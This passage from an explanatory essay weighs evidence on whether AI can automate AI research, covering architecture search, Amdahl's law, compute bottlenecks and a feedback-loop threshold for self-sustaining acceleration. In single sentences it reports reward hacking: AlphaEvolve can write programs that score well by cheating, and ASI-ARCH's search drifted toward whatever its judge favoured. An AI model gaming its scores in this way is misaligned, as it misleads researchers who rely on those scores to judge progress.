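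The successes do seem to share automatic scoring. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent test results from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same way. The newest models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. The score also has to track what people ultimately want, and AlphaChip's score often didn't.

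The search spaces have also widened. The 2016 controller chose from short lists of settings, whereas AlphaEvolve can write any program, including one that scores well by cheating. Random sampling finds little in a wide space, as in the search for Lion, so more of the success there is due to the search itself.

The least secure claim is that programs can score ever more research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They arrange the tasks of AI research as a ladder with four rungs: software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of benchmarks for the lower two rungs but none for the upper two.

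Automatic scoring has since spread to some higher-level research tasks. Toner and colleagues had suggested testing ideas by whether they lower another model's training loss, and ASI-ARCH and Karpathy's autoresearch do something close to that. Companies also use language models on an enormous scale to grade answers and filter training data. An employee of one frontier company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. Each environment needs its own way of rewarding success, so AI already helps produce the scores from which later AI systems learn.

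A language model's grade is still a proxy, and ASI-ARCH's search drifted towards whatever its judge scored highly. The most realistic test of the upper rungs so far, by Kirgis and colleagues, relied on reviews from the researchers who wrote the original papers, which would be impractical for a search that makes a thousand attempts.

### Who does the designing

One objection is that people did most of the work before the search began. Steven Byrnes, who writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities in every area, argued this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), before language models could write much code. He wrote that in architecture search, the program is "merely adjusting a handful of legible adjustable parameters" in an algorithm that people wrote. A rough calculation supports him. Picking one activation function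 out of a trillion supplies about 40 bits of information, as much as five typed characters, while people wrote the rest of the network and all the training code.

Byrnes also explains why learning algorithms should be hard for machines to design. Automated search works best on things that run quickly and are too complicated for a person to write, such as the millions of weights in an image classifier. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer, so a search can't try it millions of times, and it works by fairly simple principles that people can discover by thinking. He still expected AGI development to include searches over adjustable settings, with people as the lead designers.

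Work since then has weakened the objection but not removed it. Byrnes wrote that people had directly invented every learning algorithm his readers would have heard of. DeepMind's discovered rule for reinforcement learning is now at least a partial exception. Machines also now do more of the preparation. AgentNAS writes its own search space, and Anthropic's agents did as well from their own starting ideas as from those of human researchers. But in all these cases, people still chose the problem and decided what counted as success. The point about cost has also held up well, because nearly every search in the table ran on small models or short tests.

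### Small gains and small models

Many of the gains are small, and several shrank or disappeared when someone tuned the human baseline properly. But gains of even half a percent are normal in this field, and they add up. The computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds each year, which means training has become about three times as efficient. *From AGI to ASI* attributes this largely to many small changes, with a few breakthroughs like the Transformer contributing less. Tripling efficiency takes about 110 improvements of 1%, or 23 improvements of 5%.

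Small gains add up, though, only if they are real, they work together, and there are more of them to find. It would take nine or ten rounds of gains like Karpathy's 11% to triple the speed, and later gains would presumably be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some components have a low limit on how much they can improve. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can never become more than twice as fast. Activation functions seem to have been close to their limit since Swish and GELU.

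A gain in a small model may also vanish in a large one, as most of Muon's lead over AdamW did. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms made pretraining about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models, but 2.5 times for frontier models. If these estimates are right, the benefits of some of the most valuable ideas appear only at a scale where nobody can afford a search like ASI-ARCH's.

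They illustrate this with an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability $C$ is the product of algorithmic efficiency $A$ and training compute $T$. Suppose instead that

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T.$$

With $T=100$, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles $C$ from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ again to 200 leaves $C$ at 10,000 until someone buys more chips. If research worked this way, even a brilliant automated researcher would soon have to wait for hardware.

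The evidence doesn't show that carrying improvements over to larger models is this hard in practice. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models simply because they kept building larger models. Some machine-made improvements, such as ASI-ARCH's best designs, have also carried over to larger models. Testing a promising idea at several increasing sizes, as Lion's inventors did, filters out many ideas that only work at small sizes, though each larger test takes more compute.

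### Questions and judgement

The most serious objection concerns work that has no score, such as choosing a question or deciding what a result means. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of the research group Epoch AI. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They said high-level planning takes relatively little of their time but matters a great deal to whether a project succeeds.

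The researchers' forecasts about coding now look cautious. The two most optimistic thought that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description, which might automate half or more of their current work. Agents were doing a good deal of this coding and experimentation within two years. Anthropic says its staff have moved from chatbots that supplied short snippets to agents that sometimes write entire files. One of the more sceptical researchers had called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. In a 2026 survey by METR, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, although such self-reports are unreliable.

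The forecast about judgement has held up better, but models show signs of improving there too. Anthropic has compared its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing well at one step is easier than steering a project for six days, which the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed to do. Still, the improvement suggests that models can get better at judgement, even if nobody yet has an easy way to score it over a whole project.

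The argument for generalisation therefore looks strong for engineering and optimisation but much weaker for the rest of research. How much that matters depends on how much the rest of research delays everything else.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer science gives a first answer. Amdahl's law describes how much faster a whole job becomes when one part of it speeds up. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the remainder stays the same, the overall speed-up is

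$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

Even perfect automation of a single subtask does little to speed up research if that subtask takes a small share of the time. Suppose tuning a network's architecture takes 10% of the time on a research project, and a program makes it instant. The other 90% still takes as long as before, so the project goes at most $1/0.9\approx1.11$ times as fast.

If agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast, that work takes 0.08 of the original total time. People still do the other 20% at the old speed, which takes 0.20, so the overall speed-up is $1/0.28\approx3.6$. The people's share is then about 71% of the new total time. Even infinitely fast agents would raise the speed-up only to 5.

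The law treats the shares of time as fixed, but they aren't. If writing code takes almost no time, researchers can try things that weren't worth the effort before. They may also waste time on experiments they would otherwise have skipped. One of Owen's interviewees warned that the effect on progress could be much larger or smaller than the number of automated hours suggests.

More importantly, the law accounts for faster work but not for better results. If an agent finds an optimiser that cuts the compute needed for every training run by 10%, the laboratory can run 11% more experiments on the same chips from then on, however long the discovery took. A second discovery of the same size adds another 11%, and ten of them would nearly triple the number of experiments, whereas automating the same subtask a second time gains nothing. This compounding is the main reason to take small design improvements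 seriously, and it distinguishes them from ordinary office automation.

### Waiting for experiments

AI research also needs chips, and faster coding doesn't shorten a training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If waiting for experiments takes up 40% of a project's time and agents make everything else instant, the project can run at most 2.5 times faster, by Amdahl's law.

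Better judgement could let researchers do more with the same amount of computing, because they could run fewer experiments if they predicted results well and could stop failing runs early. The chip-design agent in AgentDSE needed only a few simulations, but most of the agents tested in MLS-Bench did worse when they had to divide up a computing budget themselves.

Nobody knows how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from past spending was inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and measure what each team achieves. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

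The agents also use chips. A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduced shows that the company's median researcher went from spending almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day in late August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is good evidence that its researchers find the agents useful. It also means that the agents increasingly compete with their own experiments for hardware.

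### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and researchers from METR, Epoch AI and several universities, try to put these effects together. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

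$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

$g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, so their ratio measures how much extra effort improves efficiency. The other two terms are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how research effort responds to AI capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

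They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The last term is about 6.5, so the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have needed to make Anthropic 15% more productive.

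The observed figure seems to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and Opus 4.8. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If they started from no gain, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

With 9% in place of 15%, the product of the three terms is roughly 0.6. An algorithmic improvement of 1% would eventually lead to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, totalling about 2.5%. A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress, but each round adds less than the one before, whereas above the threshold each round would add more.

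The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, and Cunningham and colleagues list one of tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it would lower the threshold to about 7%, which is less than the observed 9%. But the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and the gain applies only to people's work, while research effort also includes chips. One 2024 estimate puts salaries at a third of the cost of developing a model. If that is right, and an input's share of the cost reflects its importance, then making people four times as productive multiplies total effort by only $4^{1/3}\approx1.6$, or about 3% a point.

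That would also explain how Anthropic's staff can report a fourfold gain while the company finds no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. But the average over 16 points may hide a recent rise, because later models help with research much more than earlier ones did. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

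Cunningham and colleagues also describe ways an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training depends on two processes whose costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. If the two cost the same at first, eliminating the cost of one doubles overall efficiency, and progress then stalls. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the AI's design instead of the researchers' time. They expect larger gains where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and smaller gains in architecture design, where results are harder to check. Capabilities could even improve faster on optimisation problems while broader abilities improve at the old rate.

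### Two readings of the same evidence

Participants with strong views at the CSET workshop tended to fall into two groups. One group expects AI to take over a growing share of research until no work is left for people. In their view, the gain might be only 20% at first, but each improvement helps to produce the next, and the gain grows tenfold and then a hundredfold. Tasks that machines can't yet do delay progress only briefly, because faster progress soon produces machines that can do them. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the Washington think tank FAI, states this view confidently. It predicts that within a year or two each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and later to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems.

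The other group sees AI as the latest in a long series of tools, like the programming languages that replaced machine code and the spreadsheets that replaced paper. In this view, machines have taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress on those tasks means that researchers reach the next obstacle sooner. People might also keep finding new kinds of work that machines can't do, in which case research could go very fast and still depend on people.

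Both groups can point to results from the past two years. The first can cite how quickly agents moved from single components to multi-day engineering tasks, and the growing share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. The second can cite the rejected papers, the weak scores on unfamiliar kinds of method, and the many gains that shrank under scrutiny. Some parts of research now go much faster while the others limit overall progress, which fits Amdahl's law fairly well for now, but the early stages of full automation would fit it equally well.

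This is why Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance. Someone who expects an explosion can treat every obstacle as temporary, while someone who expects a plateau can treat every success as an easy case. *From AGI to ASI* notes that growth in finite systems usually slows into an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows where the curve would bend for automated AI research.

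Some observations would still help to tell the two apart. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from one rung of their ladder to the next, and watching whether researchers keep finding new tasks that only they can do. They also suggest comparing the computing power that companies give to experiments designed by AI with what they give to those designed by people, which would show how far the companies trust their models' judgement. Most of this information is private unless the companies choose to publish it.
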